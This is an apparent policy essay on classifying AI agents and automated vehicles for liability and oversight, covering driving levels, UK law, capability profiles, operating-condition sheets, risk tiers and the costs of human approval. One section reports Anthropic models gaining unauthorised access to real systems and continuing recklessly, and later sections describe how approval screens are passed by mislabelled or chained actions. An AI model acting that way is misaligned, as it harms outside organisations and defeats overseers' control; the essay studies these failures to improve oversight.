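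Canellas and Haga argued in 2020 that the makers of Level 2 systems may share liability for foreseeable driver inattention, and a jury has now reached a similar conclusion. The verdict rests on one set of facts, and the appeals court may overturn it. For now, it shows that carmakers can't count on the words "the driver must supervise" to protect them in court.

### Whom people blame when a surgical robot fails

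Jurors bring their own ideas about blame to a trial, and a survey suggests what those ideas might be when surgery goes wrong. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 2,191 people in 78 countries. Each person read five stories in which a patient was harmed and chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or somebody else.

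The survey used its own three levels. The surgeon controls the robot at Level 1, the robot does a specific task under supervision at Level 2, and it can do a whole operation with little or no supervision at Level 3.

| Level | What happened | Most common answer | Blamed the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient bleeds heavily while a surgeon operates remotely | Surgeon, 68% | 8%* |
| 1 | A robotic telescope malfunctions and misleads the surgeon, who cuts a blood vessel | Manufacturer, 70% | 70% |
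| 2 | A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer, 63% | 63% |
| 3 | A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 46% | 14%* |
| 3 | A robot using a technique it developed cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 37% | 37% |

*Calculated from the survey's totals.

As autonomy increases down the table, the manufacturer's share of the blame jumps, falls and partly recovers, rather than rising steadily. The biggest difference is between two stories at the same level of autonomy, and the obvious reason is that the machine malfunctioned in only one of them. People seem to have paid more attention to what went wrong than to how autonomous the robot was.

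In the last story, 33% of people still blamed the surgeon and 23% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues treat this as support for Elish's concept, because they classify the robot as having made all the decisions. But a surgeon in the story referred the patient for the procedure, and some people may have blamed the surgeon for that decision. Respondents could pick only one party, so someone who thought the surgeon wholly responsible would have given the same answer as someone who thought the surgeon slightly more responsible than the manufacturer.

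The sample was also more male, more educated and more medically trained than the general public. Healthcare workers were more likely to blame the surgeon, so a jury might be somewhat less likely to do so than this sample was.

The law can assign responsibility differently from public opinion. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer that has adequately disclosed a device's risks has some protection from patients' claims, which leaves more of the responsibility with the doctor. The doctrine could matter in a case like the telescope's, although a general warning may not excuse a malfunction.

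Surgical levels also leave out the hospital, because they divide the work between surgeon and robot. But the hospital chooses which robot to buy, who may use it and how much training they get. If a surgeon with only an hour's training misses a robot's mistake, we can't tell from a description of the surgeon's duties at Level 2 that the hospital could have prevented the harm.

### The UK's test for self-driving

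Britain has tried to settle part of the question for cars in advance. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not use SAE levels to define self-driving or to decide when the person in the car is immune from prosecution. It has a single test, which a vehicle may pass in some places and circumstances and fail in others. To pass, the vehicle must meet two conditions:

1. Its maker or adapter intends a feature to let it travel autonomously. This means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.
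2. It is capable of doing this safely and legally.

The first condition resembles SAE's reliance on design intent. The second goes further by requiring the government to be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its maker intends. The safety principles for that judgement must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

The government then authorises particular features. Each authorisation states where and when the feature passes the test and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass.

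While the feature is on, the user-in-charge doesn't commit an offence because of the way the car drives. The Act links the end of this immunity to a "transition demand", the car's request that the person take control within a set period. Suppose the period is ten seconds (the Act doesn't specify a number) and the user is watching a film:

- **The car runs a red light after six seconds.** The user is not guilty, because the period hasn't ended.
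- **The car runs a red light after 12 seconds, and the user hasn't responded.** The immunity has ended, so the user may be guilty as an ordinary driver would be.
- **The car runs the light after 12 seconds because it broke its own safety requirements.** The government must require the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the offence results from the car's failure to do so, the user keeps the immunity.

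This is much more useful to a court than "Level 3", because it defines when responsibility shifts and what the machine must do if the handoff fails. It also makes records important, because a user who claims immunity generally has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. A user who blames how the car reacted when they didn't respond needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

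The immunity covers only how the car drives, not the condition of the person, so someone too drunk to drive can't use it to escape a drink-driving charge. Users also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised area.

The user's immunity does not simply transfer guilt to the company. If an authorised car commits a traffic infraction, the Act lets the government order the company to prevent a repeat or compensate people who suffered. Companies that withhold safety information or give false information commit separate crimes. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened danger that then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

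The Act gives no immunity to someone who has to watch the road throughout. Vasquez's car would have failed the test because she was there to intervene immediately, and so would an ordinary Level 2 car. The Act therefore protects people who are allowed to look away but not people whose job is to supervise a machine that rarely fails, even though these supervisors are the most exposed to automation complacency.

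### Applying British car law to agents

Interface wants responsibility for agents to move in a similar way, from users to developers, but its brief is inconsistent about whether the move begins at Level 3. In a lawsuit over a Level 3 agent that booked the wrong freight ship, the user could cite the brief's summary to argue that the developer should share the cost, and the developer could cite a later passage to argue for paying nothing.

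The proposal also misdescribes the law it builds on. Interface writes that the 2024 Act uses a classification based on levels of autonomy, but the Act's self-driving test sets one threshold for a particular feature in particular conditions. The brief also says that British users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. This is almost the reverse of the Act's meaning, since the user-in-charge gets the immunity. Interface describes the immunity correctly elsewhere in the brief.

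The principle that people should not have to answer for things they could not control is still reasonable. The British example supports naming a responsible company, testing the system before use and setting a time for the handoff, but it gives little support to a five-level scale.

Interface acknowledges other weaknesses. When it published the brief in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act worked. An updated text of the Act still marks the authorisation scheme as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Agents have no comparable scheme, so users can't rely on an official check that an agent is safe. Interface therefore expects users to take more care in choosing an agent, and developers to tell them more about what it can do.

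Interface also warns that if high autonomy protected users from liability, they might run a Level 5 agent on a company's accounts without thinking about the consequences. It would leave neither side "fully off the hook", so the user would still be responsible for a careless decision to deploy the agent. This is sensible, but it means that even at the top level a court has to consider what the user knew when they switched the agent on.

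Interface hopes that liability will encourage developers to add controls, such as approval for financial transactions. That works if the approval gives the user real control. But if simply having an approval button puts an agent at a lower level and leaves liability with the user, a developer can reduce its risk by adding a button it knows people will press without reading. The law would reward developers for building moral crumple zones. To prevent this, a court should give weight to an approval only if the user could see the problem and had time to act on it.

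### When four parties share control

Driving levels divide the work between one driver and one system, but an AI agent may depend on four parties: the company that develops the model, the company that builds the agent around it, the business that deploys the agent, and the employee who uses it. Each party can change what the agent does without changing the agent's autonomy level.

Interface groups everyone who shapes the agent's technology as a single "developer" and suggests that they should often be jointly responsible. This helps the victim, who may have no way to find out which company made the mistake. Insurers could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from the responsible party. The companies still have to divide the bill, and grouping them together doesn't determine each one's share. Interface warns that the businesses deploying AI often carry an unfair share because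 they have less power in contract negotiations.

Suppose an agent, with an employee's approval, pays $40,000 to a fraudster who has sent a real supplier's invoice with a different bank account number. This could be a Level 4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver, and its level would be the same whatever the approval screen showed.

| Party | What it could have done | What it needed to know | When it could have acted |
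|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to be more suspicious of changed payment details, or warned customers of the weakness | That the model often missed this kind of fraud | Before release, or after earlier reports |
| Agent builder | Made the agent compare account numbers and show any change | That the agent could pay new accounts | Before selling the agent |
| Deploying company | Required a phone call to the supplier, or set a lower payment limit | How large the payments were and who checked them | When it set the agent's permissions |
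| Employee | Rejected the payment | That the account number had changed | While the request was open |

If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the employee had no reason to refuse, and the builder could have prevented the loss much more easily than the employee could. If a red warning said that the account was new and the employee approved it after one second, the employee is more responsible. Even then, the company may share the responsibility if it expected the employee to check 400 payments an hour.

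A useful responsibility record would contain the facts needed to distinguish these cases. For each consequential action, it should show:

- which version of the model and agent was running, and which permissions were in force
- who had set those permissions, and when they last changed them
- what the agent had found, including any warning it didn't pass on
- exactly what the person saw, when the request arrived and when they answered
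- who else could have stopped or reversed the action, and until what time

An ordinary activity log often leaves out the fourth item. It may record that an employee clicked "approve" at 14:03 but not what was on the screen. The company would also need to keep its risk assessments and earlier complaints, because the builder's and developer's best chances to prevent the fraud came months before the payment. In Tempe, a record that began when the system detected Herzberg would have included Vasquez's distraction but not Uber's earlier decision to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

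Juries can use the record to debate what each party could have done, which they can't do from the label "Level 4" alone. Two juries could still read the same record and divide the blame differently, because it doesn't establish percentages of fault.

An agent builder that holds the only copy of the record may itself be at fault, and it could lose the record or release only the part that shows the employee's click. So the deploying company should keep its own copy, and its contract should give it access to the builder's records after an accident. The UK Act offers a stronger model for cars by letting the government require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers.

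## Choosing a classification other than a single scale

An autonomy level omits most of the facts a court needs to divide the blame for a bad payment, so people who need those facts have to classify agents another way. Some schemes name their classes after what the person has to do. Others rate several properties separately, or describe where an agent may work and how much harm it could do there. These schemes suit different readers, and a company can use more than one.

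### Koopman's four driving modes

Two years before he proposed making "Level 2+" official, Philip Koopman wanted to drop the driving levels from public discussion altogether. Koopman (2022), in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, set out four modes that depend on the person's role:

- **Driver assistance:** the person drives, and the car helps with functions such as adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. It may nudge the wheel at a lane marking but doesn't steer continuously.
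- **Supervised automation:** the car keeps its lane and speed. The person watches the road, makes the turns and deals with whatever the system can't handle.
- **Autonomous operation:** nobody has to watch. If the car needs help, it asks for it and stays safe until help arrives.
- **Vehicle testing:** a trained safety driver supervises immature technology that may do dangerous things.

Each mode has its own rule about responsibility. In supervised automation, the driver is responsible unless the car is defective, for example because it fails to handle something its maker said it would. In vehicle testing, the organisation that runs the test is responsible for safety, including choosing and training the drivers. That rule would have applied to Uber in Tempe. The rule for autonomous operation is less useful because it makes "the vehicle automation" responsible, and a court can't fine software.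 The British law on automated vehicles makes a company responsible instead.

Koopman's rule for handoffs is that a person may take control when it is safe to do so, but the car may never force them to. A Level 3 car that depends on its driver to respond within ten seconds breaks this rule. Its maker would have to either make the car able to stop safely by itself, which would put it in autonomous operation, or tell the driver to keep watching. Before changing modes, the car must also confirm that the driver knows about the change. This requirement is meant to prevent the kind of confusion Kyle Shanahan described, but Koopman doesn't explain in the proposal how a car could find out what its driver believes.

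The most debatable boundary concerns turns at junctions. Koopman thought that ordinary drivers could not safely supervise a car that makes them, at least with the technology of 2022, so he classed such a car as a test vehicle or a defective product. He called this his best estimate, said it might be controversial and cited no study of drivers. This boundary would put the city-driving systems that Tesla and Mercedes now sell to the public in the testing mode, and their owners would need special training. His later "Level 2+" proposal gave these systems a separate class.

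Koopman's earlier *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) had five modes. The extra one was for a person who can ignore the driving but is still "captain of the ship", responsible for fastening children's seat belts, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. Koopman dropped it less than a year later. The shorter list is easier to remember, but it has no mode for a truck driver who may sleep on the motorway but is still responsible for the cargo.

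Classes like these are well suited to law. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, proposed a US state law with four similar modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. It would define when someone in the car has been negligent, and when responsibility passes between the computer and the person. Without such a law, they expected courts to take years and reach inconsistent answers. They also worried that companies could use the complexity of shared control to avoid liability, leaving injured people without the compensation they deserve.

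### Do drivers understand the names?

Naming a duty helps only if people understand the name. In July 2018, Seppelt and colleagues at MIT's AgeLab surveyed licensed drivers, whose average age was in the early sixties. In these surveys, 181 drivers saw names and definitions written for consumers, and 111 saw SAE's.

Each person read about six types of automation. For each type, they ticked the tasks they would have to do themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They got a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left empty.

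| What the new definition described | New name | SAE's name | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary help, such as emergency braking | Intervention Technology | No Driving Automation | SAE's |
| Person and car each do part of the driving | Assisted Driving | Driver Assistance | New |
| Car drives, person supervises | Supervised Driving | Partial Driving Automation | No clear difference |
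| Car drives, professional supervises a test | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Conditional Driving Automation | New |
| Car drives itself in some conditions | Conditional Self-Driving | High Driving Automation | SAE's |
| Car drives itself for the whole trip | Driverless | Full Driving Automation | No clear difference |

The new names did better than SAE's in two comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. This was despite an advantage: the team had tried three sets of new names and compared only the best scorer for each type with SAE's. One of the two better results also means little, because it compares a test vehicle that has a professional supervisor with SAE's Level 3, where the person has a different job.

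The scores themselves are more worrying than the comparison. Ticking boxes at random would earn an average of 2.5 points out of five. "Supervised Driving", the type where a misunderstanding is most dangerous, averaged about 2.6, and "Conditional Self-Driving" averaged only 1.62. The wording of the question may partly explain the lower score, because the definition described a car that drives itself in limited conditions, such as on motorways. A sensible person who thought about the rest of the journey would have ticked every task and lost points.

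Seppelt and colleagues recommended a simpler pair of terms: "driving" for technology designed for use with someone in the driver's seat, and "riding" for technology meant to work with no driver in the vehicle. The surveys didn't test this pair. Two words are probably easier to learn than six, but the owner of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature would be classed as "driving" while asleep, because the car still needs a driver after the exit.

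### What an agent's user would read

A developer could adapt Koopman's modes for an AI agent by showing one of four messages on the screen:

- **You do the work.** The agent makes suggestions, and nothing happens until you act.
- **You supervise.** The agent acts while you watch, and you have to catch its mistakes.
- **You can leave.** The agent asks when it needs you and waits safely if you don't answer.
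- **This is a test.** Only trained testers should use the agent, and only on copies of real files.

These messages would separate some agents that share an autonomy level. For example, two payment agents at Feng and colleagues' Level 4 might both ask for approval of unusual bills, but one waits for an answer while the other pays after an hour if nobody objects. The first agent's user can leave, but the second agent's user has to supervise because the company can lose money if a message goes unread. The ban on forced takeovers also works well for agents, most of which can pause more easily than a car can.

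However, the user's duty indicates little about the stakes. An agent that sorts holiday photographs and one that pays suppliers might both be labelled "You supervise", but the second needs much more careful supervision.

It also doesn't show whether the person can do what the message requires. For cars, Koopman deals with this by requiring supervised automation to have effective driver monitoring and a safety record at least as good as ordinary drivers would achieve without automated steering. An agent's developer would need a comparable test, such as planting errors and counting how many of them users catch. Without one, telling users "You supervise" may only shift blame for the agent's errors onto them.

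### A profile instead of a level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. For goal complexity, 0 means the agent has no goal and 5 means it can generate its own. For generality, 0 means it can't do any task and 5 means it can do every kind of human mental work.

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. The rater first judges how much the agent can change, from nothing to nearly everything, and then where it acts. The environment may be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output) or physical. An agent with intermediate impact gets E.2 in a simulated environment, E.3 in a mediated one and E.4 in a physical one.

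The table's example of a modern agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with access to tools such as a web browser. The table compares it with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a Waymo driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

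Claude gets 3 for autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It gets 3 for efficacy because it acts mainly through people but can also operate a computer. It gets 4 for its ability to balance several objectives. It works in several fields, but not in most.

Claude and a program that can only play Go have the same autonomy rating, but their other ratings show why they need different rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a use for each rating. Autonomy indicates how closely to monitor an agent, and efficacy indicates which safety measures it needs. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps a regulator decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

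For software agents, the weakest part of this classification is the efficacy rating. An agent that sends a bank transfer fits none of the three environments, because it isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out its decision and touches nothing physical. One rater might therefore give it E.3 and another E.4. A single efficacy rating can also hide differences that a profile should reveal. For example, a robot with limited movements and an agent with much wider influence through people both get E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve them.

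They rated the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would produce the same profiles. A profile also describes one version of an agent with one set of tools. Without its browser, the same Claude model would be less effective and perhaps less autonomous. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers companies an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", which, like ExxonMobil's framework, pairs what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do.

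### Robot, AI, workflow and human authority

In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things about a system:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable

Two "robotic ultrasound" systems show why this helps, because they differ under all four headings. One scans a patient's thyroid and picks out suspicious lumps by itself, while staff supervise for safety and clinicians interpret the findings. A specialist in a distant city controls the other over a 5G connection, while an assistant beside the patient helps with positioning.

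The review then sorts systems into four ordered classes: low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. Ordering the classes brings back some of the problems of a single scale, but each class has its own criteria and a list of evidence for researchers to collect. For example, a task-based system needs a defined boundary and has to stop or call for help when its confidence is low. Its evaluators should report how often it succeeded, how often people intervened and how often it made a safety stop, while J3016 has no similar reporting requirement.

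The classes are harder to apply than the four headings. The review's table of criteria lists tremor compensation, which steadies a surgeon's instrument, under low autonomy, but its illustrated examples list it under assistant autonomy. In the review's scheme, robotic competence also raises the class and human involvement lowers it, so a highly skilled robot under close supervision could be in the same class as a simple one that works alone. A hospital would do better to publish the four descriptions and treat the class as a summary.

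The headings can be applied to software by replacing "robot" with "tools". For example, a purchasing agent's tools might be able to place orders, while its model recommends a supplier. The agent might work unaided from a low-stock alert to a draft order, and a manager then approves the order and is responsible for it.

### What each party needs from the other

A profile still describes the agent more than its working relationship with people. Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots for human-robot teams, start with that relationship. Their interdependence analysis, published in 2014 as part of a method called Coactive Design, identifies what each party needs from the other at every step of a job.

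The designer breaks the job into steps and lists what each one requires. For each requirement, the designer judges whether the party doing the step can meet it alone, can meet it but not reliably, needs help, or can't meet it at all. The designer also judges whether the other party could help, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. The designer then makes sure each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

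For the invoice agent, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Step | What the agent can do alone | What it needs from the clerk | What the clerk needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Most cases | A decision on partial deliveries | The order and invoice side by side |
| Catch a changed bank account | Notice the change | A phone call to the supplier | A warning that shows both account numbers |
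| Confirm that the work was done | Nothing | An answer from whoever received it | Enough time to ask |
| Pay the bill | Send the money | Approval above $500 | A way to cancel the payment |

The second row is the most useful. The agent will notice a changed digit that a tired clerk would miss, but only the clerk can phone the supplier, and the clerk has no reason to do so without the agent's warning. Fraud gets through if either does the step alone, so it makes little sense to ask which should have more autonomy.

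Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team placed first of 26 in operating a simulated humanoid robot in disaster-response tasks. That is better evidence than most classification schemes have, but the win also depended on the skill of the engineers and operators, and we can't tell from one contest how much the method contributed.

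The analysis suits the people who design the work. It takes time, applies to a single job and needs repeating when the agent changes. It also produces no label, so a buyer can't use it to compare two products at a glance.

### Operating conditions for an agent

The social researchers who criticised the driving levels wanted descriptions to begin with the conditions in which a vehicle can operate. Several recent papers propose the same for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending this set of conditions, known as the operational design domain, from cars to AI systems in general. It criticises most assessments for examining a system's general properties and ignoring where people will use it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about railways, also argues that all AI applications would benefit from an operational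 design domain, and mentions a model for finding welding defects in photographs.

Weather and road type matter little to an office agent. Its operational design domain would list what it can reach and change:

| Condition | What the sheet might specify for an invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Reads invoices, searches orders and submits payments, but can't run code or send email |
| Accounts | One company bank account, and a login of its own instead of an employee's |
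| Data | Supplier and order records, but no payroll |
| Spending | Up to $500 a bill and $5,000 a day |
| Reversibility | Only payments that the company can still cancel that day |
| Other agents | Takes requests from the ordering agent and can't start new agents |

The daily limit matters as much as the limit per bill. Without it, a fraudster could send 100 invoices for $499 each and collect $49,900, and no one would have to approve a payment.

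The sheet should also specify what the agent does when it reaches the limits of these conditions, for example when a bill arrives in a foreign currency.

Some limits hold whatever the agent does. The payment system can reject a $600 bill even if the agent tries to pay it. Other limits depend on the agent's judgement, because only the agent can recognise, for example, that an "invoice" is really a contract to buy something new. A company should use limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement wherever it can, and concentrate its testing on those that do.

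Similar documents already exist under other names. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes an "Agentic Job Description" that covers the knowledge an agent works from, the systems it can act on, and how someone verifies and approves its results. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, includes guidance on bounding risks by defining an agent's limits and permissions.

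No sheet can list every situation an agent might face. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, so testers have to cover the essential ones. Office work is hardly more predictable. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts traditionally write operating conditions by hand early in development, and proposes a way to derive them from data instead. A company could do something similar with an agent's logs, which would show the suppliers, amounts and tools it has dealt with. Someone would still have to judge whether the agent had worked safely in those conditions.

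### When the stated conditions are false

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

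The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run without human intervention. Most scales would put them at or near the top, and would have put them at the same level if the test environment had been sealed. An autonomy level does not record what the models were connected to, which is the most important fact about these tests.

A sheet of operating conditions has a place to record whether the test environment can reach outside addresses, but the entry can be wrong, as the instructions were in this case. Somebody has to check the conditions before the agent starts, here by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. A sheet with a space for that would at least have made the omission visible.

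Anthropic faults the models as well as the conditions. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. One stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran parts of that test. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also that its models should behave well when isolation fails. A buyer should therefore ask for a test in which the stated conditions are false, to see whether the agent notices and stops.

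### Combining autonomy with possible harm

A list of conditions doesn't tell a company how much checking an agent needs. Liu and colleagues designed ARC, their risk framework, to produce that answer. Besides choosing an autonomy level, the rater scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- **Control:** human supervision, scope of decisions, authority to act, and control over other agents
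- **Spread:** whether actions set off further actions, how many systems the agent reaches, how many people it could harm, and whether anyone can undo what it does
- **Data:** sensitivity, how long the agent remembers, harm from combining information, and routes by which data can leave

The worst score largely determines the tier. The controls range from documentation and activity logs for low-risk agents to outside validation, reports to regulators and possibly board approval for high-risk ones.

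Liu and colleagues rightly argue that no number of low scores should cancel out one serious risk, as would happen if the scores were averaged. One of their examples, an advisory system that may use medical or financial records, averages only 1.42 but still counts as high risk.

They calculate an average, which they say helps to separate low risk from medium, but it has no effect under the published rules. An agent that scores 1 on everything always averages 1, and a single 2 is enough to put an agent in the medium tier.

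The tiers also skew toward high risk. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical agents and found four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code scored medium-risk. If nearly every agent needs extra controls, the framework does little to help a company decide where to focus.

The scores are open to dispute. The example transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 for authority to act and is rated medium risk. But under the framework's own criteria, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would make the example agent high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that users should repeat it when an agent gets new tools or a new job. A company using ARC should keep the twelve scores and the reasons for them, because the risk tier alone would not show this kind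 of disagreement.

LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI assessment tools, treats autonomy as one risk factor among several, as ARC does. It lists eight factors to weigh before deployment, including autonomy level, access to sensitive data and the reversibility of the agent's actions.

### The case for keeping a short scale

Defenders of levels can reply that the alternatives are too complicated for most people to use. A single digit fits on a product label or in a law. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ratings, each from 0 to 5, allow 1,296 profiles, and few buyers would know whether 3-3-4-3 is safer than 4-2-3-3. An inspector would have to check four judgements instead of one, and a company could dispute each.

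The alternatives themselves support this reply. The clinical review sets out four headings but then sorts systems into four ordered classes, and ARC reduces twelve scores to three tiers. This suggests that people who have to make a decision want a short answer.

One compromise is to keep the levels and state the person's duty at each one in plain words. NHTSA does this in its guide for drivers, which captions Levels 0, 1 and 2 "You drive, you monitor." That is much clearer than "Partial Driving Automation", the name of Level 2. It also shows that, for the driver, three of the six levels amount to one class.

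The AgeLab surveys weaken the claim that levels communicate well. People can easily repeat a level's number without understanding what it means.

The argument about enforcement is even weaker when applied to a particular agent. An inspector can test whether an invoice agent can pay a $501 bill without approval, but would struggle to test whether it is "Level 3". British law specifies where each self-driving feature may operate and whether it needs a user-in-charge, without relying on SAE's levels.

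Levels have an advantage when a regulator oversees thousands of products and can't read a detailed description of each. The regulator can then use a short scale to decide which products deserve a closer look. The inspection itself should rely on the detailed description, and the company should be able to show how it derived the level from that description.

### Matching the scheme to the purpose

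The best choice depends on who will use the classification and what they have to decide.

| Purpose | Suitable scheme | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users what they have to do | Classes by duty, such as Koopman's modes | Whether ordinary users understand the duty and can perform it |
| Designing how a person and an agent share a job | Interdependence analysis | Whether it still holds after the agent changes |
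| Comparing different agents | A profile, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's | Whether independent raters agree |
| Reporting what a medical robot does | The four headings in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* | Whether the evidence covers the task in question |
| Giving an agent access to live systems | A sheet of operating conditions | Whether the conditions are true, and what the agent does when they aren't |
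| Deciding how much review an agent needs | Risk tiers, such as those of Liu and colleagues | The separate scores and the reasons for them |
| Defining which products a law covers | A short scale or a single threshold | Whether the law adds its own safety requirements |
| Working out who was responsible for harm | The duty in force at the time, with a record of events | Whether the person could see the problem and act in time |

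## One coding agent classified in several ways

Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. It takes a ticket such as "the login page times out", finds the cause, edits the code, tests it and releases the fix. With the same model and tools, the company can have a person approve every action or only those that can't be undone.

All figures for this company are assumed. The agent takes 300 actions a day, 3 of them faulty. Fifteen are irreversible, such as emailing customers or deleting data that has no backup. On average, 0.6 faults a day, or three every five days, are in irreversible actions. The other 2.4 are in actions the company can reverse, such as edits to code under version control.

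| | Setting A (assumed) | Setting B (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a person approves | All 300 | The 15 irreversible ones |
| Time spent on each | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total review time a day | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share of faults the person catches | 50% | 90% |
| Irreversible faults that get through | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Reversible faults that run | 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 | 2.4 |

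The agent has less autonomy in Setting A, where it must ask before doing anything. Yet over 250 working days, 75 irreversible faults get through in Setting A, compared with 15 in Setting B.

Setting B lets more faults through in total, 2.46 a day against 1.5, because nobody reviews the reversible actions beforehand. The company saves 70 minutes of reviewing a day but has to find and undo 1.2 more reversible faults, so it saves time overall if each fault takes less than about 58 minutes.

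### When Setting B is worse

Setting A matches Setting B on irreversible faults when the reviewer catches 90% of faults, since 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06. A reviewer who could catch 90% of faults in 20 seconds, 300 times a day, would make Setting A safer, because they would also stop most of the reversible faults.

Setting B also depends on correct labels, because an irreversible action that the software marks as reversible runs without approval. If the software mislabels a share *m* of the irreversible faults this way, Setting B lets through 0.06 + 0.54*m* of them a day, which equals Setting A's 0.3 when *m* is about 44%.

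A reversible fault can also become permanent if nobody notices it until the backup has expired. When a share *u* of the reversible faults goes unnoticed for that long, Setting A causes 0.3 + 1.2*u* permanent faults a day and Setting B causes 0.06 + 2.4*u*. Setting B is worse once *u* passes 20%. If both problems occur, Setting B becomes worse at lower rates of each. At 15% each, it causes 0.50 permanent faults a day, compared with 0.48 in Setting A.

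Labelling errors are likely because a command's name may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an AI model labelled 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do. It matched the human label for the main action on 90% of the tools and the full set of labels on 69%, though the test deliberately included many hard cases. The model read each tool's description, not the particular command, which is a serious limitation for a coding agent because its command line can list files or delete them. If the company labels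 the whole command line irreversible to be safe, the reviewer would again have to approve almost everything.

An action can also be harmful only because of earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. The coding agent could do the same by copying customer records into a test file and later asking to publish the code.

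### Are the assumed catch rates realistic?

Hossain and colleagues also tested approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. When the screen also showed the exact details of the command, they refused 57% and took 23 seconds. The assumed values of 50% and 20 seconds fall between those results.

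The best screen showed the user's original instruction and linked the request to the earlier steps that mattered. With it, people refused 76% of unsafe requests and took 33 seconds. With a plain log of the same facts, they refused 68% and took 39 seconds, so extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement. The difference between those two screens could be due to chance, though. No screen reached the 90% refusal rate assumed for Setting B. At 76%, Setting B would let through about 0.14 irreversible faults a day, still less than half of Setting A's 0.3.

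The volunteers also refused 8% of safe requests with the short description and 14% with the best screen. At those rates, the company's reviewer would block about 25 good actions a day in Setting A and two in Setting B.

A real reviewer in Setting A would probably do worse than the volunteers, because only one request in 100 is faulty and there are 300 to read. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Over 300 requests, that reviewer would catch about 32% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer with 15 requests would never tire. Turan chose this fatigue curve without measuring it in people, so it illustrates the risk but can't be used to estimate the company's catch rate.

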